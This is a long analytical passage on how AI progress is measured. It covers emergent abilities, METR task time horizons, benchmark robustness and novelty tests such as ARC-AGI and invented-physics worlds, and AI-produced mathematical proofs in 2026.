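Across the first four rows, accuracy per token rises by 15 percentage points at each step. The first step barely changes the score, while the last raises it from 11% to 60%. Someone who saw only the score would think the model had suddenly acquired the skill. For some of the abilities in the 2022 paper, the jump became a steady rise when Schaeffer and colleagues used a measure that gives partial credit.

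But people usually need the whole answer. A bank transfer with nine of the ten digits right goes to the wrong account, and a program with one wrong character may not run. The jump from 11% to 60% therefore makes the model more useful, even if nothing sudden happened inside it.

I think both sides are right here, because they are answering different questions.

Schaeffer and colleagues' point is that someone who had tracked accuracy per token could have seen the gain coming. In practice, a forecaster has to know in advance which finer measure to track and how many parts of the answer must be right. *Small-Scale Experiments* concludes that even well-chosen measures only reduce the irregularity, and Lourie and colleagues cite work on tasks that remain "stubbornly emergent".

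The table also shows why a score near zero, which sceptics might cite, is poor evidence that a skill is out of reach. Models that score 0.1% and 1.3% both seem hopeless, but the second may be two modest improvements away from passing more than half the time. A sudden rise in scores is likewise poor evidence that progress has accelerated.

### Emergent abilities and emergent intelligence

A jump in a score also doesn't show what changed inside the model. Krakauer and colleagues point out that physicists call a property emergent when it lets them describe a system in fewer terms. For example, we can use water's pressure and total mass to predict how it flows, without following each molecule. They would call a model's new ability emergent only if researchers found a similarly compact mechanism behind it. A program that doesn't work until its last component is in place also improves abruptly,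 but they wouldn't call that emergence.

Krakauer and colleagues distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence. A capability is skill at some task, while intelligence means using a few compact ideas to solve a broad range of problems quickly and with little effort. Physicists, for instance, used the inverse square law for gravity and then for electricity and sound. A calculator contains many efficient procedures, but it can't draw an analogy between two of them or adapt one to a new purpose. The researchers think that language models have at best shown emergent capability, and that training them to do well on more and more benchmarks gives little reason to expect emergent intelligence.

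A model could gain many separate skills as it grows without getting any better at learning new ones, so those gains alone may not show progress toward general intelligence. Researchers could test whether larger models learn more easily by comparing how many examples larger and smaller models need to learn an unfamiliar task.

Their verdict on current models is less secure. They base it partly on Anthropic's remark that the mechanisms inside Claude are massively complex. But the same Anthropic study found that Claude uses one addition feature in sums, tables and citations, which is a modest example of what Poincaré, whom they quote, called "giving the same name to different things". Their definition of intelligence also includes economy of effort and energy. Under that definition, a machine that matched people at everything but used far more electricity would be capable but not intelligent.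 Chen and colleagues would say that the definition confuses intelligence with efficiency.

### Measuring ability in hours of human work

Most benchmarks have a maximum score, so progress on them must eventually level off. The nonprofit METR avoids this by measuring the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

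METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is the geometric mean of their successful times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that we can write as

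P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^s)

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, s determines how steeply success falls on longer tasks, and H is the time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. With H = 2 hours and s = 1, the agent would have an 80% chance of success on a half-hour task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour one.

The horizon describes how hard the tasks are for people, and agents usually finish them several times faster. The horizon also averages over very uneven results. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

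METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase each year, compared with a little over threefold at the older rate. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

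Small gains in reliability can produce growth like this, for the same reason that they produce jumps on ten-token answers. An agent that makes a fatal mistake on 1% of its steps has an even chance of getting through 69 steps. Halving its error rate to 0.5% doubles that to 138 steps. The original paper attributes most of the growth to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, together with better reasoning and tool use.

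### Doubts about the hours

METR has said that its measurements are becoming less certain. It considered any horizon above 16 hours unreliable on the task set it used until this autumn, because few tasks were left that the best models could fail. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives an example in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

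The new set has longer tasks, but few people will spend several weeks on a task just to be timed. Most of the set's human completion times are therefore estimates, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

Errors in the human times affect the horizons more than the trend. If every task took people twice as long as METR estimated, every horizon would double but the doubling time would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertain times and failed human attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a consistent error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The reanalysis did not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the longest tasks would be longer than they seem, and the doubling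 time could change too.

Equal steps on METR's scale may also not be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to work out how a task's difficulty for AI depends on how long it takes people. Difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fast growth on the chart could partly reflect an easy stretch of the scale.

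METR's tasks require no knowledge of a particular company or project, so it compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. The tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole.

Its November update therefore included some tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks are too few to fit a trend, but models have improved on them. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations,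 while every model a year earlier was clearly below it.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports a larger gap, using data on work inside OpenAI and Google. According to Faisal's summary, models could do real tasks with 80% reliability only if the tasks took people up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. The comparison is rough because Naam converted scores on a different index into time horizons, and he lists the objection that some of the real tasks may have been impossible. Still, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on its employees' tasks than on METR's original ones, so the direction of the gap is probably right.

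### Climbing a tree to reach the moon

If the measurements are sound and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it would grow from 27 hours to 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, in 22 months. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, this would take 43 months. Both projections depend on the trend continuing.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an early critic of AI, compared claims of progress towards machine intelligence with the belief that someone climbing a tree is making progress towards the Moon. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell used this comparison to challenge the assumption that narrow and general intelligence lie on one continuum, so that each success at chess or language is a first step towards general intelligence. Like Dreyfus, she thought the recurring obstacle was giving machines common sense.

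The climber is right that he is getting closer to the Moon, but at the top of a 20-metre tree he has covered only 20 metres of roughly 384,000 kilometres. His progress may even follow an excellent trend. If he was one metre up on the first day and has doubled his height every day since, he is at 16 metres on the fifth day, and extending the trend puts him on the Moon within another 25 days. We can't see the problem in any measurement of his height so far. We know he will stop because we know that trees grow only so tall. In the terms used for AI, his claim of progress is true, but his claim that this method will get him to the Moon is false.

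The image shows that this combination is possible, but it isn't evidence that AI is in the same position. We know how tall trees are and how far away the Moon is, but nobody knows how far language models can improve or how far they are from human-level general intelligence. The comparison also fits a chess program better than a system that improves in many fields at once. METR found similar exponential trends in time horizons outside software, although the horizons differed greatly between fields.

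### Engines before thermodynamics

One reply to Dreyfus is that engineers have often made things work long before anyone could explain them. Steam engines, for example, improved greatly without a theory of heat. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712. James Watt greatly improved the design in the 1760s, and by the 1830s the best engines in Cornwall did more than ten times as much work per bushel of coal as the early ones. Sadi Carnot published the first theory of how much work an engine can get from heat in 1824, and the laws of thermodynamics followed around 1850.

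This is a good answer to the claim that progress requires understanding. It is a weaker answer to doubts about extrapolation, because the theory, when it came, revealed a limit. In modern terms, an engine that takes in heat at temperature T₁ and gives it off at T₂ can turn at most a fraction

1 − T₂/T₁

of that heat into work, with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. For steam at 150 °C and a condenser at 40 °C, the limit is 1 − 313/423, or 26%. The earliest engines managed roughly 1%. Someone who saw efficiency double several times and extended the trend would have predicted 32% after five doublings and 128% after seven. The engineers' records gave no hint of the limit.

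We also remember the steam engine because it succeeded. Dreyfus titled his 1965 report *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. Alchemists worked without a correct theory too, and they became skilled at distilling and purifying substances, but this brought them no closer to making gold in a furnace.

The people who improved steam engines also had some understanding of how they worked. Watt didn't know what heat was, but he had worked out that Newcomen's engine wasted most of its steam by reheating a cold cylinder at every stroke, so he knew what to change and roughly how much he could gain. AI developers have similar partial knowledge about data, training and network design, but interpretability research is still far from a general explanation of why their methods work. In Johnson's article, Bergen admits that the builders do not know why they succeeded and adds that this gap "grows more important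 as the systems grow more capable".

### What drives the trend

METR fits an exponential curve because it matches the data much better than a straight line or a curve that shoots up to infinity. It rejects a logistic curve, which starts like an exponential and then levels off, because it has seen no sign of a slowdown. It adds that small differences in the early data would lead to very different estimates of the final level.

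We can infer little about a ceiling from the present data. On a logistic curve with ceiling K, growth at horizon H is slower than exponential growth by the fraction H/K. If the ceiling were 1,000 hours, growth at 27 hours would be only 2.7% slower, and the doubling time would be 3.7 months instead of 3.6, a difference no current measurement could detect. Even a ceiling of 100 hours would lengthen the doubling time only to about 4.9 months, which is a smaller change than the trend's speedup over the past two years, and that speedup had other causes.

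Knowing those reasons would help more than adding points to the chart. One reason is probably reinforcement learning. The research group Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies had focused and where a computer can check the answers. If a company raises the share of its computing power that goes to reinforcement learning from 1% to 50%, it increases that kind of training fiftyfold without buying new chips, but it can't do so again. If this drove the acceleration, growth should slow once the share is large, unless budgets grow faster.

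AI's contribution to AI research could instead shrink the 3.6 months further, because better models would help produce better models sooner. METR examined Anthropic's research in early November and estimated that its models' capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR thinks AI's own contribution to the research probably explains most of the speed-up.

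These two explanations fit the same past points but imply different futures, so extrapolating without knowing the mechanism is risky, and more so the further ahead the forecast goes. In January 2026, Cotra mostly extended the trend and forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a range of 15 to 40. By March she thought this much too conservative. In November METR reported 27 hours, close to her first forecast, though it had changed the tasks in the meantime. The trend has therefore been useful for forecasting a year ahead, even for people who could not explain it. A forecast of year-long tasks requires six more doublings, and it assumes that whatever drives progress on checkable software problems will keep working on much larger problems.

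## Benchmarks, reworded questions and unfamiliar tasks

Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Hardly anyone needs the answers to those particular questions, so the score matters because of what it suggests about how the model would do on other tasks it might be given. A driving test depends on the same kind of inference. It lasts less than an hour, but it works because someone who can park and change lanes safely in front of an examiner can nearly always do so elsewhere.

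### When a score is evidence of a general ability

Melanie Mitchell explains in The Yale Review why this inference often fails for AI. One reason is that the model may have seen the questions before. GPT-4 did extremely well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones, so its score on the older problems partly reflected memory.

A model can also be right for the wrong reasons, as BERT was when it relied on words such as "not". A network that was very accurate at spotting malignant skin lesions turned out to rely partly on rulers, which appeared more often in the training pictures of malignant lesions. Psychologists have known about this problem for over a century from the case of Clever Hans, a horse who seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. He was responding to small movements that his questioners made without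 noticing, and he failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. According to Quanta Magazine, Mitchell uses the horse as a cautionary tale for AI.

Her other two conditions concern the limits of test scores. A model may answer a question correctly in one wording and fail in another, so a single accuracy figure is weak evidence of how robust the ability is. And a score on a test designed for people may not mean the same thing for a machine. We can infer a good deal when a person passes the bar exam because no human candidate has memorised thousands of books and a large part of the internet.

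Mitchell describes AI's abilities as "jagged", or uneven even across similar tasks, whereas good human drivers can usually cope with a new roundabout. Sutskever said that models generalise much worse than people and called this "a very fundamental thing". If he is right, a high score is weaker evidence of broader ability in a model than in a person, even when the questions have not leaked.

### Small changes to familiar questions

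One way to check is to change a question slightly, such as by adding an irrelevant detail. Suppose Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, though five of Sunday's are rather small. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, because the small ones still count. A model that answers 185 has subtracted the five small ones. This shortcut is understandable, because nearly every number in a school arithmetic problem is needed for the answer.

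Researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to problems from a popular benchmark, and every model they tested did worse. Accuracy fell by more than 60 percentage points in the worst cases, as Zhang (2026) notes in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*. A child who could solve the original problems might sometimes be misled by such details, but a drop that large suggests the weaker models were matching problems to patterns.

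In 2025, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues described a different gap, between defining a concept and using it, which they called "Potemkin understanding" after the fake villages of Russian legend. They tested models on concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions about 94% of the time but often failed to recognise or produce examples. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme.

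The paper's argument about tests matters more than its result for any one model. An exam for people can be short because people misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways, so a few good questions will catch most misunderstandings. If a model can misunderstand the concept in ways no person would, it can pass the same exam without understanding it.

### Easy questions, answered sixteen times

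The models in both studies are now old. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 newer ones on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three variations, which might rename the objects, reorder the clauses or alter the picture while keeping the task equally hard.

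Each model made six attempts at every question. On the usual measure, the share of attempts that are correct, the best five models scored 96% to 98%. The researchers then calculated a stricter score, the chance that a model gets a whole family right when it answers each of the four questions four times. If c of the six attempts at a question were correct, the chance that four attempts picked from those six are all correct is

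C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from c. This gives 1 for six correct attempts, 1/3 for five, 1/15 for four and 0 for three or fewer. Multiplying the results for the four questions gives the family's score.

A model that makes one mistake in its 24 attempts at a family is right 96% of the time, but its consistency score is 1 × 1 × 1 × 1/3, or 33%. Averaged over all the families, the best five models scored 86%, with GPT-6.2 Astra highest at 92.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 was right 91% of the time on one try but scored only 63% for consistency.

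If a model's errors were spread randomly, 97% accuracy would give a consistency score of 0.97¹⁶, or about 61%. The leading models score higher because their errors cluster on particular questions. When one of the top 12 models made errors in a family of four questions, they usually fell on just one question, and the model got the other three right every time. Kelly and colleagues conclude that the models rarely lack the underlying ability. This describes jaggedness well, and it shows why one failure is poor evidence that a model can't do a kind of task.

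Rewording itself seems to cause much less trouble here than in the kiwi study, since the variations were about as hard for the models as the originals. The two studies aren't quite comparable, though, because the kiwi problems added a trap to published questions, while here both versions were new. Models still fell for traps in 8% of the wrong answers, where they solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. But on mathematical and symbolic questions, GPT-6.2 Astra's consistency was 98.3%, so the best model now avoids nearly all such mistakes. Opus 5.5 scored 75% on the same questions.

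### Errors of sight

About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture, most often by misjudging a position or direction or miscounting objects. When Kelly and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, its consistency rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and symbolic questions but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones. A model can check a sum by writing it out, but more reasoning probably can't recover a detail it missed in the picture.

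Other tests show the same weakness. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), three people averaged 96.1% on 85 visual puzzles, some of which involved counting faces or regions. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%. On *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 questions about pictures, models also consistently failed on things people see easily. But models' vision is improving quickly. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 30.5% for consistency on the vision questions in Humanity's First Exam, and Fable 5.2 scored 62.4%.

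The exam does not show that the models are less reliable than people. People working without tools got 90.8% of the original questions right on one try, which is lower than the best models' scores. Nobody tested whether people were consistent. If their errors were random, they would get all sixteen answers right only about 21% of the time, though human errors presumably cluster too. Kelly and colleagues chose the questions partly because at least one earlier model had got them wrong, so the scores do not represent everyday use.

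The models tended to do better on the types of question that people found harder. Across 19 types, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models did badly at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which were among the easiest tasks for people. A model will therefore look superhuman on a benchmark made up mainly of logic puzzles and very weak on one made up mainly of pictures, and neither score measures how close it is to human-level general intelligence.

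### Puzzles and games with unknown rules

Rewording a question tests whether a model can handle small changes. A harder test is to give it a task it has never practised. François Chollet, an AI researcher, created the ARC-AGI benchmark for this purpose in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. The rules differ from puzzle to puzzle, so memorising old answers helps little.

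ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the benchmark, introduced a harder second version in March 2025 and a third in March 2026. The third consists of simple games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to win.

| Version | Introduced | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Near zero for the first language models | Up to 87.5% (OpenAI's o3, December 2024) |
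| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 24% (winning entry, 2025 competition) | 91.25% (winning entry, 2026 competition) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Below 1% (GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7) | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra, with OpenAI's preferred setup) |

The third row shows a steep rise in nine months, but some of it came from changes in how the model was run. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes the early results, all below 1%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes the changes. One setting kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next, and the other condensed long histories so that the model could continue. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

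GPT-6 Astra's results in September had the same gap. It scored 62.7% with the standard setup, in which a model carries forward only the notes it saves, and 99.9% when it could also reuse its earlier reasoning, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% and 100%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score with the standard setup, 81.2%.

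The standard setup is better for comparing models from different companies, because they all work under the same conditions. But the higher figures are a better guide to what these systems can do, because a person who forgot her reasoning after every move would also do badly. Those figures are scores for a model together with its memory software, not for the model alone.

ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, so it was not winning by trying everything. Nobody had given it the rules of the games. It worked them out, wrote them down as compact logical rules in its own shorthand, and used them to keep track of each game and plan its moves. The transformer trained on planetary orbits, by contrast, predicted well without finding a compact law. Astra's performance is some of the best evidence that a current system can build a working model of an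 unfamiliar domain, though these domains are small and their rules are exact.

### Discovering invented laws of physics

Science usually requires finding rules in noisier data. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) presents 22 simulated worlds whose physical laws differ from ours. In some, gravity fades unusually fast with distance or a force changes over time. Others contain particles the AI agent cannot see.

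An agent investigates a world by placing test particles, choosing their speeds and receiving slightly noisy records of how they move. After several rounds it submits a program that predicts motion and a short explanation of the world's physics. To pass, it needs a prediction error below 10%, measured against how much the particles' positions vary, and an explanation score of at least 0.9 out of 1. Another AI model scores the explanation using a guide that experts wrote for each world.

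The best agent, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 26% of the worlds on one attempt and half of them at least once in five attempts. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 22% and 36%. Both had most trouble with hidden structure, such as unseen particles or an extra dimension. Wiemann and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to too little experimentation. In one case, an agent didn't measure at enough different times to notice that the force was changing.

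GPT-5.5 made more accurate predictions than the other model but passed fewer worlds. After the fourth round of experiments, its prediction errors kept shrinking, but its explanations did not improve significantly. The researchers think it settled on a law early and then adjusted the numbers instead of reconsidering the law, much as astronomers refined their calculations without changing their theory of the heavens. The two models' average explanation scores were almost equal, at 0.59 and 0.61, so the better evidence for this interpretation is how GPT-5.5's results changed over the rounds.

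Even so, passing any of these worlds is impressive because the agent can't look up the answer. The results also improved quickly. GPT-5.4, the version before GPT-5.5, passed less than 5% of the worlds in five attempts. Wiemann and colleagues report results only for models, so we can't say how many worlds a physicist would solve under the same conditions.

### When familiar physics gets in the way

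Zhang made it harder to rely on textbook physics by describing invented worlds in everyday language. In one, a push determines an object's speed instead of its acceleration, so a block moves at full speed the moment someone pulls it and stops the moment they let go. A second follows Aristotle's mechanics, in which heavy things fall faster and fire naturally rises. In the third, called Decay World, every measurable quantity in a closed system shrinks by 1% per second, including the width of a swing and the heat of a cup of water.

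The models had to infer rules from 10 to 12 observations, rewrite them in a form that others could apply, predict new cases, and review their own work. Zhang ran Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro five times each in every world. Together they passed 6 of 15 trials in the first world, 6 in Aristotle's and none in Decay World.

Of 60 numerical predictions in Decay World, 37 were right and the other 23 had the right direction but the wrong size. The models often applied the decay to energy. The energy of a small swing is proportional to the square of its width, so if energy shrinks by 1% per second, the width shrinks by only about 0.5%. A swing that starts 10 cm wide would then be about 6 cm wide after 100 seconds, whereas in Decay World it would be 3.7 cm. The models could state the new rule but went back to the familiar one when they calculated. When asked to review their work, they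 reported no error in at least two-thirds of the trials that contained one.

This fits Sutskever's remark about generalisation well, but the low pass rates exaggerate the problem. Zhang banned words such as "force" and "gravity", and counted any use of them as an error, even when a model was only saying that the concept did not apply. In the first world, GPT-5.5 got the physics right in all five trials but failed three because its list of rules was badly organised. If only the physics had counted, the three models would have passed 9 of the 15 trials. Each stage was also a separate conversation, so a model that left out a rule while rewriting its list could not go back to the observations to recover it. A physics student might also use energy by mistake in Decay World, and a comparison with students would show how much of the failure is peculiar to models.

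GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, the strongest models in both physics studies, scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in the spring. They did much better at finding invented laws of motion than at games that people can solve. This is another example of jaggedness and another reason not to rely on a single test of novelty. The physics studies also tested models from before the sharp rise on ARC-AGI-3, so current models may do much better.

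### Ten abilities in one percentage

If no single test is enough, researchers can combine many. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025), which gave GPT-5 its score of 57%, does this. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from the results of many human intelligence tests.

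The ten abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed. Each counts for 10% of the total. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but nothing for storing long-term memories, because it could not keep learning from experience as a person does.

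The scores for individual abilities are more useful than the total. A system with full marks on nine abilities and none on the tenth would score 90%, but if the tenth were memory, it would have to relearn its job every day. Burnell and colleagues treat even one below-median faculty as a significant weakness, so GPT-5 would have fallen short by their rule whatever its average.

A theory of human abilities may also fit machines poorly. Psychologists grouped tasks together because people who do well on one tend to do well on the others, which need not be true of machines. A few mathematics questions may therefore be enough to judge a person's mathematical ability but not a model's.

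The 57% is also the score of a model released in August 2025, so it is a poor estimate for today's systems. Results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest large gains in reasoning about new problems, and results on Humanity's First Exam suggest gains in vision. Progress in memory is harder to judge. ARC-AGI-3 agents now keep notes or earlier reasoning throughout a game, which is an improvement but not the same as learning a job over several months.

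### Training for the test

Sceptics say scores are rising because companies train for the tests. A company can do this without cheating, by generating thousands of puzzles like the published examples and rewarding the model for solving them. Keeping the final questions secret prevents memorisation but not this kind of practice. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's own technical report, concluded that the reasoning of frontier models still depended on how well their training covered a subject, and that this had created new forms of contamination.

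A result from this year's competition also supports the sceptics. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. The model is tiny by current standards and nobody would call it generally intelligent, so a substantial part of ARC-AGI-2 must be solvable with a narrow skill.

The usual reply is that researchers designed each new test to resist the methods that had beaten the last one, and models passed the new tests too. The dates support this up to a point. A model first scored above 85% on ARC-AGI-1 about five years after its launch. Competition entries passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 about 20 months after launch, and GPT-6 Astra nearly completed ARC-AGI-3 in a little over five months. If practice on old puzzles had taught models only methods specific to those puzzles, we would expect each new format to set them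 back for about as long as the one before.

But the winning entries on ARC-AGI-2 were systems that people designed for the competition. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes one highly ranked example, which scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards. It combined an open language model with several agents that wrote and checked programs and kept files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses. Frieder credits many design and training choices rather than any single component, so the system's success is partly evidence of his own skill at analysing the test.

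Astra's result is stronger evidence of general ability, because the same model also writes software and discusses contracts. The result still depended on the setup, and no model has scored above 81.2% under standard conditions. OpenAI could also have trained Astra on similar games. If companies published their training data, it would be much easier to tell whether this affected the result.

Humanity's First Exam is a cleaner check, although it was designed to expose failures. Its authors wrote the questions between May and July 2026, kept only those that at least one of their reference models got wrong, and released none until November. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the questions were finished. Their developers could not have trained on the questions, yet the best of these models answered nearly all of them correctly. Practice on similar questions might explain some of this, but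 the exam covers 20 kinds of task, and a company that trained a model to do well on all of them would have given it a fairly broad ability.

Models have not passed every test of novelty, so the reply fails if it means that they have. No model has yet passed all the worlds in DiscoverPhysics or any trial of Decay World, and researchers still find tasks that are easy for people and hard for models. These failures are evidence that human-level general intelligence has not arrived, at least if the definition requires every ordinary ability, but they are not good evidence against progress, because the gaps have been closing on very different kinds of tests. The scores are weaker evidence about whether scaling will be enough, because larger models, better memory software and reinforcement learning all contributed to them.

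Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans a fourth version of its benchmark for early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas and not just new combinations of known ones. Such tasks will be difficult to write, because the people writing them have to know the answers, and a developer can then practise on similar tasks. Open research problems don't have this weakness, since no answers can leak until somebody solves them.

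## New mathematics, research work and forecasting by AI systems

By February 2026, AI systems had solved some of the thousands of questions that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. Citing mathematicians such as Terence Tao, Quattrociocchi and colleagues wrote that these results came mainly from rapid search and recombination of existing techniques. That was a fair reading of the evidence they had.

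The first serious challenge to it came on 20 May, when an unreleased OpenAI model found a counterexample to a conjecture Erdős made in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n dots on a flat sheet can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) calls the result the first historically significant proof from an AI model and says that it used ideas from a distant field, although human mathematicians substantially improved on it within weeks. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the counterexample came from a simple query to a chatbot.

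In August, OpenAI published a proof about how quickly the chance of winning falls when players who share quantum particles play many copies of a game at once. Henry Yuen, who had spent a couple of years on this subject as a graduate student, judged in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026) that the proof went beyond his own method and used tricks that were probably known in other fields. Both results are still a kind of recombination, but mathematicians build careers on connecting distant fields.

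### Local smoothing and VP ≠ VNP

The autumn proofs were much larger, and confidence in them rests mostly on the proof-checking language Lean. A Lean proof is written as code, and a small program called the kernel accepts each step only if it follows from the rules of logic and earlier steps. Lean can't check whether the theorem in the code is the one people care about, as 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) points out, so somebody still has to read the definitions and the final statement.

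The local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge posed in 1991, says that waves can focus extremely sharply only for a short time, so the focusing at a random moment should be far weaker than at its sharpest. A proof in every dimension also proves the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little room a needle needs to point in every direction. Quanta Magazine's *‘Once in a Century’ Proof Settles Math’s Kakeya Conjecture* (2025) illustrates this with a pencil on a desk. Spinning the pencil about its middle sweeps out a circle, but clever sliding uses much less of the desk. A set that contains a needle in every direction can even have zero volume. The Kakeya conjecture says that if the needles have a small thickness δ, the volume they fill shrinks more slowly than any fixed power of δ, even δ^0.01, as δ gets smaller. People did not prove this in three dimensions until 2025.

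OpenAI's model produced its proof of local smoothing on 18 October, and a Lean version was ready the next day. *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026) reports that the key step was a newly constructed auxiliary differential equation. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data", which other people have yet to turn into understanding.

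On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI published proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from 1979 about two formulas that look almost the same, the determinant and the permanent. For a 2 × 2 table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For the 3 × 3 table containing the numbers 1 to 9 in order, the determinant is 0 and the permanent is 450 (Gil, 2026, *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*).

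Written out in full, each formula for a 20 × 20 table has about 2.4 quintillion terms. The minus signs allow shortcuts that find the determinant in a few thousand steps, but nobody had found a similar shortcut for the permanent. The new proofs show that none exists if we may only add and multiply. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the number of steps that each proof shows to be necessary. We can write Anthropic's figure for an n × n table as

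n^(c · (log n)^(1/3))

where c is some positive constant. The power of n keeps growing, so the figure eventually overtakes n¹⁰, n¹⁰⁰⁰ and every other fixed power, though very slowly. In more than forty years, according to 新智元, nobody had proved that the permanent needs more than about n² · log n steps.

Anthropic's paper on VP≠VNP is 70 pages long, lists Claude as its only author, and comes with 73,000 lines of Lean, while OpenAI's paper comes with 440,000 lines. When 张 (2026) reported on the two releases in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, no mathematician had yet checked Anthropic's proof completely by hand. 张 also reports that the two proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps, and that Tom Gur of Cambridge considers the advance far beyond mathematicians' previous techniques.

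### A new code for Unique Games

With the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, we can look more closely at whether an idea was new. OpenAI released the proof on 6 October as part of a large collection, which it describes in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Subhash Khot posed the conjecture in 2002. It concerns puzzles such as painting every house in a town when each rule links two houses, so that the colour of one determines the colour of the other.

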